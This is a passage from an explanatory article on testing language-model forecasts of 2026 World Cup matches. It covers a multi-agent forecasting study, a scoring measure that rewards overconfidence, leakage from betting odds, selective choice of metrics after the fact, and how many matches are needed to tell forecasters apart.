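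An error in the coding would also affect the betting results, because ordinary match bets are settled after 90 minutes. If five winning bets on favourites at odds of 1.70 should have lost, the profit from backing every favourite would fall by 5 × $170 = $850, to about $190. Grok's average stake was $61, so the same correction could remove about $500 of its $650 profit. Claude bet on draws more than the others, so its loss might be smaller than reported.

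### Specialist agents and a flattering measure

If language models make similar forecasts because they read the same pages, giving them different jobs might help. Varghese, Bickmann and Sandmann (2026) tested this in *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting*, using four Gemini 3.1 Pro agents on the last 56 matches of the tournament. One agent studied statistics and another studied recent news, such as injuries and press conferences. A third criticised their forecasts, and a fourth, the meta-agent, used the others' work to make a final forecast.

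Each of the three forecasting agents named the three scores it considered most likely and gave a probability for each. A predicted score earned up to six points, with some credit for the right winner or goal difference. The main measure was the sum of each score's points multiplied by its probability.

| Forecaster | Main measure | Total probability of the three scores | Main measure ÷ probability | First choice exactly right |
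|---|---|---|---|---|
| News agent | 1.066 | 0.386 | 2.76 | 7 of 56 |
| Betting market | 1.033 | 0.359 | 2.88 | 11 of 56 |
| Meta-agent | 1.030 | 0.393 | 2.62 | 5 of 56 |
| Statistics agent | 1.009 | 0.382 | 2.64 | 7 of 56 |

The news agent came first on the main measure, but that measure favors overconfidence because a higher probability can only add points. If the news agent had given its first choice in every match a probability of 100%, it would have scored 2.71 instead of 1.07 with the same picks. Varghese and colleagues warn that the market's lower total probability affects its comparison with the news agent. Dividing by that total roughly corrects for this and puts the market first.

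The extra agents added little. The two specialists each predicted three scores per match, and at least two of the three were the same in 50 of the 56 matches. The meta-agent never predicted more than one score that neither specialist had predicted. The meta-agent did worse than the news agent on the main measure and got fewer exact scores right.

Two other studies, which Varghese and colleagues summarise, also found language models close to the market. WorldCup Arena tested six models on all 104 matches. They did about as well as backing the bookmakers' favourite, and a majority vote among them did not help. The similarly named WorldCupArena tested 13 systems and found only small improvements over the market. It found no reliable benefit from web search. LLM-SoccerArena did find one, but it was only just significant after correction (p = 0.045).

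### What recording a forecast in advance rules out

A prospective test rules out memorised results and leaks from the match itself, but only if the researchers keep every forecast. If someone privately records ten forecasts and publishes only the best one afterwards, the timestamps don't make the result more credible. LLM-SoccerArena's public archive keeps failed requests as well as valid forecasts, which makes missing forecasts easier to notice.

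Recording forecasts before the matches does not show where their information came from. An agent that copied the closing odds would have scored 0.498 in LLM-SoccerArena, better than six of the seven models. Varghese and colleagues told their agents not to use odds but did not block betting sites. Even an agent that follows this instruction can be influenced by the odds indirectly, through a newspaper preview. The ensemble openly uses odds, so its success is not independent of the bookmakers. Pooling a language model's forecasts with the closing odds, as in the Serie A study, would test whether the model adds any information to the odds.

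Analysts can also wait until after the matches to choose a measure that makes a model look good. In LLM-SoccerArena, Mistral's forecasts from two hours before kick-off had an accuracy of 65.9%, the highest of any forecaster and above the market's 63.5%, but their Brier score was the second worst. In WC2026-Agents, Gemini had the best calibration of the four agents but the worst Brier score. Forecasters can prevent such selective reporting by publishing their main measure along with the forecasts and checking that it does not reward exaggeration.

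In the same way, people tend to remember the forecasters who named the champion and forget the others. Before the tournament, a model in the University of Liverpool's *Is it Euro 2024 all over again?* (2026) also had Spain as favourites, and predicted that they would meet England in the final. Noone (2026), in *Here's who'll win the World Cup, according to science*, recalls that a German octopus correctly picked Spain in 2010.

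### What 104 matches can show

A World Cup has enough matches to show that these forecasts are better than guessing. The 95% interval for Gemini's Brier score 24 hours before kick-off is 0.433 to 0.587, well below the 0.667 for equal probabilities. Distinguishing good forecasters from each other takes far more matches.

In Serie A, the closing price had a better RPS than the goal model by 0.0067. The difference between the two forecasts' scores varied from match to match with a standard deviation of about 0.055. If differences at the World Cup vary by the same amount, the average over 104 matches has a standard error of

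0.055 / √104 = 0.0054

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.011, on either side, which is more than the gap of 0.0067. A model that much worse than the market could therefore easily finish a World Cup ahead of it. A difference of this size would be statistically significant in only about one tournament in four.

Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of matches needed is

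n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.055 / 0.0067]² ≈ 530

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. That is about five World Cups, or twenty years, by which time the language models in the test would be long obsolete.

Smaller gaps are even harder to detect. Gemini's Brier score lead of 0.001 over the closing odds in LLM-SoccerArena has a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.008. The two sets of forecasts were so similar that the difference between their scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.036 per match, but confirming a lead of 0.001 would still take roughly 10,000 matches. Gemini was also the best of seven models, so some of its lead is probably luck.

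League football provides matches much faster. Schröder and colleagues plan to extend LLM-SoccerArena to the 2026–27 seasons in England, Spain and Germany, a combined 1,066 matches. If the variation is the same as at the World Cup, one season across the three leagues would be enough to detect an RPS gap of about 0.005.
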